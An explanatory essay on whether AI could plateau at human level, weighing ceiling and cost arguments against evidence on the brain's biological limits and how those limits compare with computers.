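# Can human-level AI stay below superhuman ability? The limits of human intelligence and the cost of superhuman systems

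## What "human-level" and "superhuman" mean, and the two arguments for a stop between them

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that does virtually all cognitive tasks about as well as people do. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it within the next decade, and forecasters commonly expect AI to keep improving after that. But some people argue that AI could reach human ability and then stop, either because human thinking is already close to the best possible or because anything better would cost more than it is worth.

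Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI stops at human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will match human research labour within the next two decades, and possibly well within one. If AI stops there, science gains a very large workforce of roughly the kind it already has. If AI continues to improve, the AI researchers keep getting better, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that society could face a series of transformations instead of one. Safety plans depend on it too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, does not rely on human overseers alone, because supervision gets harder as a system's ability moves further beyond the supervisor's.

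AI that never rose above human level could still become very cheap and very numerous. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends hold, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, even if models became no more capable. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

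### How developers build and test AI systems

Most of the systems discussed here are large neural networks. Each network, or model, is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a huge number of adjustable values. Training sets those values. The model produces an output for an example, a program measures the error, and an algorithm shifts each value slightly to reduce the error. These steps repeat across an enormous body of text, images and other data, much of it made by people.

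Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples to copy. The model tries an action or an answer and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The early version of DeepMind's Go program learned partly from human games, but a later one reached superhuman play purely by playing against itself.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Developers use training compute to make a model, and inference compute is used each time somebody runs it. More inference compute can improve answers, for instance by letting a model reason at greater length or generate many solutions and pick one. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so halving the operations a method needs counts the same as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times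 from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold rise each year. They warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and with people. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, models went from barely better than guessing to better than PhD-level experts in 18 months, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A model that reaches a benchmark's top score may still be able to improve, but the benchmark can no longer measure the improvement.

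### Which human, and at what price

Writers mean different things by "human-level", depending on which humans they compare AI with. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. Shah and colleagues plan for "Exceptional AGI", which at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. When they ask whether AI has a ceiling, they compare it with the most capable human for each task. These standards differ greatly. Most adults cannot program, for example, so a system at the median for programming can hardly program at all.

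*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that no single person meets the best-human standard at every task. Only humanity as a whole does. A machine that equalled the best surgeon at diagnosis, the best advocate at argument and the best mathematician at proof would surpass none of them in their own field, but it would have a range of abilities that no person has ever had.

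The term "human-level" is also ambiguous about price. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguished a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost from one that does so for the price of a human, and thought the expensive machine could plausibly arrive years earlier. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Such a machine would matter for how people react to AI and whether such a system might do harm, but it would take nobody's job. For questions about employment or economic growth, the relevant machine is one as cheap as a worker. Two surveys of AI researchers, in 2016 and 2022, included price in the definition, asking when unaided machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

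Grace also noted that a machine's skills develop at different rates, which alters the question about a stop. By the time the slowest skill reaches human level, others will have passed it long before. A machine built in 2015 with every human skill would have been far better than people at arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because today's models already exceed humans in many respects. AI Impacts considered a looser definition, under which a human-level machine is merely competitive with a person, better at some skills and worse at others. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so by that measure a microscope might count as superhuman.

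AI cannot stop at human level on everything, because it passed that level long ago at arithmetic, and the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. It is still unclear whether AI will stay at human level on the tasks that matter, such as scientific research, engineering, running organisations, persuasion and designing better AI. An AI that reasons like a good scientist and makes no arithmetic errors can be compared to a scientist with a calculator, but there is no precedent for one that reasons far better than the best scientist.

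Superhuman AI is AI that is at least human-level on virtually all tasks and substantially better than the best humans on some important ones. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies with an example from baseball. Running, throwing and hitting are separate skills, but every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at all three, and so is plainly the better player. The definition of superhuman AI relies on the same kind of comparison. If a machine is no worse than humans at any task and much better at some, we can rank it above them without deciding how to weigh memory against imagination.

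Chess engines and AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, fall outside the definition because they are only narrowly superhuman. They are better than any person at one task but lack general ability. Superintelligence is well above superhuman AI. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. (The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.) A single system that matched the experts in every field but surpassed them in none would exceed their definition of AGI and fall far short of their definition of superintelligence.

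Universal AI, which exists only in theory, is at the far end of the scale. It is based on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to simpler ones. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises this score by definition. No computer can run AIXI, though real systems can approach it from below. Intelligence on this measure is a continuum, and the human level has no special place on it. This doesn't rule out a stop near human level, because the measure covers every computable task, and humans might still be close to the best possible performance on the few that people care about.

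### The two arguments

The first case for a stop, the ceiling argument, runs as follows.

1. On each task that matters, there is a level of performance that no system people could build would exceed.
2. On virtually all of those tasks, the best humans already come close to that level.
3. So AI that matches the best humans can become hardly any better on the tasks that matter.

The cost argument grants that there is room above us and denies that anyone will pay to occupy it.

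1. AI that is substantially better than the best humans on some tasks that matter is possible.
2. To develop and run it would cost far more than to develop and run human-level AI.
3. For everyone who could pay, the added performance would be worth less than the added cost.
4. Nobody builds a system on which they expect to lose.
5. So nobody builds superhuman AI, although somebody could.

The ceiling argument starts from the premise that intelligence has limits, which is true of any finite machine. The dispute is about how close humans are to those limits. The argument requires humans to be close in every important field, so it fails if even one, such as drug design or the design of AI itself, leaves a lot of room above the best human.

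A ceiling can also have several causes, which affect how long it would last. The task may impose it, since nobody can improve on perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Physics may impose it, if brains already think about as well as any physical system can. Or the training method may impose it, if a model that learns from human examples has nothing more to learn once it has matched them. In that case the ceiling lasts only until someone finds another method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a related limit, an "irreducible error region" in which a model has extracted everything relevant that its fixed data and design allow. Hestness and colleagues, who proposed it, found it only in a toy experiment and thought most applications were still far from it. Such a limit depends on the data and the design, so it need not fall at the human level.

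The cost argument depends on how much value superhuman AI would add once human-level AI exists, which may be much less than it would add in a world without AI. Some products stop gaining from better models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a voice-controlled application that recognises a fixed set of commands, and so becomes no more useful with a model that is more accurate on rare words. AI Impacts concedes that people already obtain most of the available value when they choose lunch from a menu or make a booking. But these are small tasks. To support a general stop, the same would have to be true of research and engineering, and for every possible builder, including governments that want a military advantage and do not measure the return in money.

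The cost argument also requires that superhuman systems stay too expensive to run. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system ten thousand times too expensive to run would become affordable in under seven years. Unless these declines end, high costs would only delay superhuman systems, whereas a limit set by the task or by physics would be permanent.

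Either argument would be enough on its own. They contradict each other on any given task, because the cost argument starts from the premise that superhuman performance is possible, which the ceiling argument rules out. But a sceptic can apply one to some tasks and the other to the rest, or can hold that one of them must be right without knowing which, so anyone who expects superhuman AI has to answer both. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because progress can flatten out even without a ceiling if each gain costs more than the last.

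### Positions from 1965 to 2026

The best-known argument against a stop is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician, imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of mental work. Designing machines is itself mental work, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human. Both arguments for a stop apply between human level and that point, and his reasoning doesn't explain how AI would get from one to the other.

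Kelly's 2017 essay in The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, touches on both arguments. He asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, and he expects cost to limit the emulation of human thought. He admits he could be wrong and rates the chance of superhuman AI as very low but above zero. CITP replies that superintelligence could exist even if all his main claims were true, because it would only have to outperform us, and need not be limitless or resemble us.

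AI Impacts argues the opposite in ten steps. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible (1), nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit (2), and machines have some built-in advantages, such as speed and not having to fit inside a skull (3), so superhuman AI is very likely possible too (4). People can't make everything that is possible. No one could reproduce the exact configuration of water at Niagara Falls over the past ten minutes, for example, even though it has just occurred. But AI Impacts sees no such obstacle to superhuman AI (5), and present AI already does many human-like tasks by methods that people could extend (6), so people can very likely build it (7). Superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market (8), and its makers could expect to keep a good part of that value (9), so somebody will probably build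 it (10).

Step 2 answers the ceiling argument on the grounds that there is no known reason for such a ceiling, though AI Impacts add that they have not seen a careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is. Steps 8 and 9 answer the cost argument, but less fully. AI Impacts call step 9 relatively uncertain because social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive. A bigger problem is that the ten steps include an estimate of what superhuman AI would be worth but not of what it would cost. The estimate of worth also assumes a wide gap between human-level AI and the best feasible system. If human-level AI came first and took over most of the work, the labour market could no longer be used to measure what a better system adds.

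Shah and colleagues address only the argument for a ceiling at human ability. Their "no human ceiling" assumption is that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable humans. They give three reasons. AI already clearly outperforms the best humans at several tasks, including chess, Go and protein structure prediction. AI development is moving towards general systems, so they expect superhuman performance to spread to more tasks. They also know of no principled argument that progress would end at parity with humans. They call their evidence for this last point "somewhat anecdotal" because it consists mainly of having looked for such an argument and found none, but they add that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike human ones.

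The claim about generality looks like the weakest of the three. Specialised programs won the listed victories, mostly in games with a clear winner, and by the paper's own account, general systems were still well below human experts on many tasks in April 2025. More recent work has strengthened the claim. Genewein and colleagues cite mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. A safety plan also requires only that superhuman AI be a serious possibility, and Shah and colleagues claim no more than that.

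In *From AGI to ASI* (first published in June 2026 and since revised), Genewein and colleagues make a stronger judgement, that AI is unlikely to level off around human ability, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together as well as what one can do alone. Their reasons are advantages that grow with compute: faster input and thought, larger memory, a choice of hardware, exact copying, and the direct sharing of experience between copies. Copying and sharing help groups most, so the judgement is less certain for a single system compared with a single outstanding person. The paper is also not fully independent of the one by Shah and colleagues, since they share three authors, Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, and both come from a company that builds these systems. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI could plateau somewhere, and think diminishing returns or hard limits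 on effective compute might determine where, but they see little reason for the plateau to fall at the human level.

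## Biological limits on the human brain

AI Impacts knew of no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of intelligence. But biologists have found several reasons to think they may be near the limit of what evolution can do with brain tissue. A brain needs food, cooling and a lot of internal wiring, and it has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth. Each of these makes a bigger or faster brain more of a burden to the animal.

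The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses. A pulse travels along a neuron's output fibre, or axon, and reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses. Much of the processing behind planning and language happens in the cerebral cortex, a folded sheet of grey matter a few millimetres thick. Grey matter holds neurons, synapses and short fibres. The white matter underneath consists of long axons that link distant areas.

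### Energy

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. The share is 2 to 10% in most animals, according to *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003), and 60% in human infants. The brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons and already has to eat for about eight hours a day. One explanation for why humans have more, described in *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, is that our ancestors learned to cook, and cooked food yields more calories than raw food.

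Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts the brain's heat output at about 15 watts. This is roughly 310 kilocalories a day, or under 4 for each billion neurons. A brain with twice as many neurons would need another 310 kilocalories a day if each neuron used the same amount of energy. People in rich countries today could get that from a few slices of bread, but the extra need could be fatal to a forager in a bad season.

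Energy also limits how often the existing neurons can fire. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that, given the energy each pulse uses and the brain's total supply, the average neuron in the human cortex can sustain less than one pulse per second, compared with about five in a rat. If every long-range axon carried 100 bits per second, the cortex could move about a terabit per second, comparable to the capacity of the internet backbone in 2002. It never reaches that rate because most of its neurons are inactive at any moment. Estimates of the most energy-efficient share of active neurons range from 1% to 16%. Synapses also save energy by failing to pass on arriving pulses, typically between 50% and 90% of the time, which halves the grey matter's energy use. Because each neuron has around 10,000 synapses, these failures need not lose much information.

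### Wiring and signal delays

If every unit in a network connected directly to every other, ten units would need 90 one-way connections and a hundred would need 9,900. No large brain could hold that much wiring, so neurons connect mostly over short distances. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, while two distant neurons have about a one in a million chance.

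Even with such sparse links, the volume of wiring grows faster than the volume of grey matter as brains get larger. The number of long-range fibres rises in proportion to the volume of grey matter, V, and their average length rises in proportion to V^(1/3). If their thickness stays the same, the volume of white matter should grow as V × V^(1/3), or V^(4/3). At that rate, doubling the grey matter requires about two and a half times as much white matter. Measurements from 59 mammal species, which Laughlin and Sejnowski reproduce, give a slightly lower exponent of 1.23.

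Longer fibres also delay signals. A thicker axon carries pulses faster, but it takes up room, which lengthens the paths between neurons. One analysis that Laughlin and Sejnowski describe found that local delays are shortest when wiring fills 60% of the grey matter, which is close to the share in real brains, so brains seem to have evolved the best arrangement on this one measure.

Hofman uses the growth of wiring to estimate how large a primate brain could usefully become. He fitted curves to the volumes of grey matter and white matter (the wiring) in monkeys, apes and humans, and extended them to brains larger than any primate's. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35% in a human, and would make up about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Because the cortex and its wiring take a growing share of larger brains, the space left for everything else, such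 as the cerebellum and brainstem, would peak at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of about 3,500 and fall to zero at about 8,750. Hofman takes the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity, because a larger brain would have more cortical neurons but would integrate their activity less well. A brain at that peak would be two to three times the size of ours, which measures about 1,400 cubic centimetres.

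The model assumes that the brain's design stays constant as it grows, and it uses the volume of the non-cortical parts as a stand-in for processing capacity, which it never calculates. A model by Cochrane and colleagues (1995), which Hofman cites, instead estimates how much information a human-type brain could process per second given its connections and the speed of its axons. It places us 20 to 30% below an optimum at about twice our present brain volume. The two models roughly agree on the optimal size, and the second suggests that the extra tissue would bring only a modest gain. This explains how Hofman can conclude that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence even though his own model peaks at a brain size far above ours. But nobody knows how much 30% more processing would improve our science or planning.

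Heat and blood supply look less restrictive. Hofman expects that the circulation could evolve to supply a bigger brain, and cites an estimate that heat and energy alone would not limit the brain's size until it was at least ten times larger. An elephant's brain already weighs 4 to 5 kilograms.

### Noise

Evolution might instead have packed more neurons into the same skull by making them smaller, but small neurons are unreliable. An axon carries its pulse through ion channels, which are pores that open and close partly at random. The random openings average out in a thick axon, but a very thin one has so few channels that a chance opening can disturb the signal. According to simulations that Laughlin and Sejnowski cite, this noise sets a minimum axon diameter of about 0.1 micrometres. Axons in the mouse cortex already average about 0.3 micrometres.

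Greater precision also takes more energy. A neuron's signal-to-noise ratio improves only with the square root of its number of channels, so doubling it takes four times the channels and four times the energy. Spreading information over many noisy neurons uses less energy than running a few precise ones. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, attributes this style of computation to the small amount of energy a neuron can handle for its size.

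### Birth and childhood

A larger head makes birth harder and more dangerous for mother and child, but Hofman doubts that the pelvis limits adult brain size, because much of the brain's growth comes after birth and could continue for longer. That growth would require more time and energy during childhood. Bigger-brained primates mature later and reproduce more slowly, and a human infant's brain uses most of the body's resting energy for years before the child can feed itself. People with a mutation that made them cleverer as adults but delayed their first child by several years could easily have fewer descendants.

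### Why evolution might have stopped here

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig built a general argument from such drawbacks in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011). If greater intelligence had helped our ancestors more than it harmed them, they reason, it would probably have evolved. Some of the trade-offs they describe are between traits, as when a larger head makes birth more dangerous. Others are within a single ability, which can work worse when there is too much of it. Stimulant drugs tend to help people with poor attention but can impair people whose attention is already good. A memory that keeps everything also keeps trauma and useless detail. On this view, an ability is usually already near its best level, and raising or lowering it makes things worse.

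A hump of this kind depends on the surroundings. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed testing any supposed improvement to human biology by asking why evolution had not already made it. They accept three kinds of answer.

- The trade-off has changed. A trait that cost too much on the savannah may be affordable now, or may pay off in tasks that did not exist then.
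- Evolution wanted something else, in the sense that selection favours descendants, while people also value things like knowledge and happiness.
- Evolution could not get there. It works by small steps that must each survive, it is slow, and it can't use materials that cells are unable to make.

Greater intelligence meets all three criteria. Food is plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the pelvis. Talent for mathematics brought our ancestors few extra children, so selection for it was weak. No sequence of small mutations will replace axons with metal wire. Hills and Hertwig may well be right that a cleverer human would have done worse 50,000 years ago, but their argument gives no reason to expect the same of a researcher today.

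### Ten bits a second

Some recent work suggests that people think far more slowly than the parts of the brain would allow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits per second amounts to choosing among about a thousand possibilities each second.

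The rate for each activity is the number of different outcomes a person could have produced, converted to bits and divided by the time taken. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard a finger strikes the key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The other rows below come from record performances.

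| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters at about 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the same survey, speech runs at 39 bits per second, reading at 28 to 45 and object recognition at 30 to 50. These rates are all tiny next to the 1.6 billion bits per second that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit. A single cortical neuron can carry about 10 bits per second, which matches the estimate for a whole person.

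Critics mostly object to what the estimate omits. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), in *The New York Times*, that the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that describing posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. (Angle's company, Paradromics, makes brain implants and would benefit if the brain had more to transmit.) Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the measurements but notes that they count only high-level choices. A cube solver decides to turn a face, and the fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the rest. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether the brain also runs a faster stream of plans that never reaches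 behaviour.

These objections don't overturn the estimate for deliberate choices, which matter most for research or planning, but they do show how little it measures. A low bit rate limits the speed of thought without necessarily limiting its quality. A chess grandmaster and a beginner may choose moves at the same rate, even though the grandmaster's moves are much better.

The cause of the slowness matters more to the ceiling argument. Zheng and Meister suspect that it lies in the brain's evolutionary history. The first nervous systems steered an animal towards food, and an animal can follow only one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited this limit, which would explain why even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. The limit survived because our ancestors lived where the world changed slowly enough for 10 bits per second to suffice. Zheng and Meister reject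 noisy neurons as the cause, since a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey. Jiang adds that the brain's timing may be tied to the body's. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, perhaps because the muscles they control all work at about the same pace.

The brain also seems to have more memory capacity than it uses. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who memorised day and night for a century would take in under 4 gigabytes, and that the genome could add less than 1 gigabyte. The brain's synapses could in principle store about 50,000 gigabytes. That is a generous upper bound, and the brain may need some of the excess because it stores things in crude but workable ways. Still, if these explanations are right, people think slowly and serially because of an old design that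 was good enough, and neurons could support faster thinking. Zheng and Meister present this as a hypothesis, and the cause remains unexplained.

### Exceptional people and the genetics of intelligence

The differences between people also suggest that the brain's biological limits leave room for greater intelligence. Albert Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average man's. He had the same kind of neurons as everyone else and roughly the same energy supply, so brains under the same constraints on size and wiring can differ widely in ability. This doesn't disprove the ceiling argument, that no one could exceed the best humans. But the best living mathematician is only the best of about eight billion people, and a larger population would probably contain a better one.

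In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu tried to estimate how much higher human intelligence could go. Thousands of genetic variants appear to affect intelligence, each very slightly, and within the normal range their effects roughly add up. Hsu supposed there are about 10,000 and imagined a person with the favourable version of every one.

Suppose each of the 10,000 variants has a helpful and an unhelpful version, both equally common, and all the effects are the same size. The average person then has 5,000 helpful versions. As with 10,000 coin tosses, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average, is half the square root of 10,000, or 50. Somebody with all 10,000 helpful versions would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations. IQ tests assign 15 points to each standard deviation, and Hsu put the result at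 more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubted that scores in that range mean anything.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that both versions are equally common. If 99% of people already have the helpful version of each variant, the average person is only 100 helpful versions short of the maximum and the standard deviation is about 10, so the maximum is 10 standard deviations above the average instead of 100. A person at that maximum would still exceed anyone who has ever lived, but by a much smaller margin.

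A more serious problem is that the effects of genetic variants may stop adding up. Geneticists measure these effects in ordinary people, nearly all of whom are within four or five standard deviations of the average, and a relationship that looks linear within that range may not be linear beyond it. Many of the variants presumably work through the same energy supply and the same neural connections, so the thousandth improvement may do less than the first, or may interfere with the others. Some may be harmful in other ways, as Hills and Hertwig would expect. Animal breeding has produced both large gains and harmful side effects. At eight weeks, meat chickens bred by 2005 weighed more than four times as much as a 1957 strain, well outside the old range, but such birds are prone to leg and heart disease. The genetic evidence makes it likely that biology could produce people somewhat more intelligent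 than any so far, but we can't determine from it how much more.

### The first species to build a civilisation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives another reason to expect that intelligence greater than ours is possible. Evolution changes a species over hundreds of thousands of years, whereas civilisation went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000. A species clever enough to accumulate technology would therefore have done so long before evolution could make it much cleverer. We should expect to be, in his words, "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has made the same point, arguing that if a less intelligent species could have built a civilisation, it would have done so first, and its members would now be debating this question at their lower level of intelligence.

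The argument assumes that intelligence was still rising when our ancestors crossed the threshold for civilisation. Fossil brain sizes fit this poorly. *Messing with the mind* reports that the hominin braincase tripled from about 450 to 1,350 millilitres over three million years, but the growth ended before civilisation began. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean of 1,499 millilitres for 29 humans of the Upper Palaeolithic, before farming. The average brain then shrank by about 10% in the last 10,000 years, according to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*. Volume is a crude guide to intelligence, since Neanderthals averaged 1,415 millilitres and built no cities, and some of the earlier growth may simply reflect larger bodies. Still, a long rise followed by a levelling-off is what we would expect if the disadvantages of a bigger brain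 had grown to match its benefits.

The timing of agriculture raises a similar doubt. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people in several separate regions took up farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A warmer, steadier climate and accumulated knowledge explain this better than a sudden rise in intelligence on several continents at once. People may have been intelligent enough to build civilisations long before conditions allowed it.

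Being close to the minimum also doesn't imply being far from the maximum, since the two could be close together. But evolution never selected anyone for the ability to design drugs or prove theorems, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain shaped by foraging and social life were nearly the best possible at either.

The ceiling argument requires a limit on any system that people could build, but the biological evidence is much narrower. Hofman's peak applies to a primate brain of constant design, the tight energy budget to a body that lives by foraging, and the minimum axon width to a fibre that signals through ion channels. Together, these limits make it plausible that evolution could not have made our ancestors much more intelligent without disadvantages that outweighed the benefits.

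## Which of the brain's limits also apply to computers

Most of the brain's limits come from living tissue or from the body that has to feed it. A computer has neither, but it still needs energy and wiring and has to get rid of heat. Some of the brain's limits therefore don't apply to computers, and others apply less strongly, though the brain may still be more energy-efficient.

### Speed

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second. A modern chip runs about two billion clock cycles per second, roughly ten million times as many. Nerve pulses travel at up to a few hundred metres per second, and light, which can carry signals between computers, is about a million times faster. AI Impacts quotes these figures from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who took them from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

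A faster clock does not by itself make a computer think better. A traditional processor takes only a few small steps in each cycle, whereas the brain's hundred trillion or more synapses all work at once. Jacob Cannell points out in his online essay *Brain Efficiency* that people can recognise a complicated scene in between a tenth of a second and a second. That leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred successive steps of about 10 milliseconds each, so the brain must do a lot in each step. If matching the brain took 10^15 operations per second, a middling estimate, a 2 GHz chip would have to perform 500,000 operations in every cycle. AI chips can do this because they have thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, but they have far fewer units than the brain has synapses, so much of their advantage in clock speed goes into making up the difference.

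Extra speed also improves answers less than one might expect. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 30. A machine that checked every possibility could look only about four moves further ahead if it were a million times faster. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. Speed would still be very useful to a machine that already reasoned like a good scientist. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, even if its thoughts were no better than a human's.

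### Size, wiring and noise

Computers don't have to fit inside a skull or through a birth canal, and some fill warehouses. They can also spread out much further than a brain before signal delays become a problem. In the millisecond that a fast nerve pulse takes to cross 10 centimetres of brain, light travels 300 kilometres. But chips also work faster than neurons, and light covers only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a chip running at two billion cycles per second. A computer the size of a building therefore can't act as one very fast processor. Its parts have to do most of their work locally and exchange results less often, as distant areas of the cortex do.

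Wiring limits chips for nearly the same reason that it limits brains. If engineers make every component half as wide, four times as many fit on a flat chip, but only twice as many wires fit along its edge, so data from memory has to wait to enter the chip. Cannell estimates that a single AI chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store one. About a thousand chips together could store the network and run about a thousand copies of it at once, but they would spend most of their energy moving data. Fetching 10^15 bits from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this energy use by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it.

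Noise limits computers much less than brains. A neuron needs about four times the energy to double its precision, but a digital circuit doubles its precision by adding one binary digit to each number. Digital circuits also restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 as they pass it on, so small errors don't build up.

### Memory, lifespan and copying

People can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds. Genewein and colleagues report that the models have also memorised large parts of the internet, and they expect both abilities to grow with more compute.

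Having a large memory doesn't ensure that a model uses it well. Genewein and colleagues concede that current models still struggle with very long tasks and with continual learning, which means continuing to learn new things while in use, as people do throughout their lives. These look like weaknesses of present designs, since nothing about digital hardware requires them, but nobody has shown how to remove them completely.

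Computers don't share the brain's limit on lifespan. A human expert may study for 25 years and work for 40, and whatever she never wrote down or taught is lost when she dies. Chips also wear out, but an operator can move a model and everything it has stored to new ones. The model doesn't tire during the day or decline with age, and an operator can pause it for years and resume it where it stopped.

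Copying may be an even bigger change. Every surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning, but a developer can duplicate a trained model in full, including its memories. Identical copies can also learn together. Each copy works on different examples, the training program averages the adjustments that those examples call for, and every copy receives the result. (What large numbers of copies could achieve together is a separate question.)

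Genewein and colleagues caution, however, that shared experience has limits, because watching somebody else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. A recording of a driver who braked shows what happened next, but not what would have happened if the driver had swerved. They also discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, that slow communication has been good for human thought. People can exchange so little information that they have to form compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine with fast connections may never need such ideas and so may never develop them. Training on human writing seems to supply at least some of them, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

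### Energy and Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information, known as Landauer's limit after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Before the erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the memory has half as many possible states as before. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must gain what the memory lost, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat is

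kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that ran on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The limit applies only to erasing information, and calculation itself requires no minimum energy. Suppose a computer adds two eight-digit binary numbers, keeps an eight-digit sum and discards the originals. It held 16 bits and now holds 8, so it must use at least the minimum energy for erasing 8 bits. A "reversible" computer, which never erases information, could in principle use less energy than the limit seems to allow, but engineers have not made one practical.

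To compare the brain with this limit, or with a chip, we need to know how much computing the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods of estimating this. He measured computing power in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

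Carlsmith's main method estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to imitate the brain's parts closely enough to do the same tasks. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passes on between 0.1 and 1 pulses per second, and imitating the effect of one pulse might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. A second method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole. Carlsmith trusts it less, partly because the retina may not be typical. A third uses Landauer's limit. If every operation erased at least one bit, the brain could not do more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

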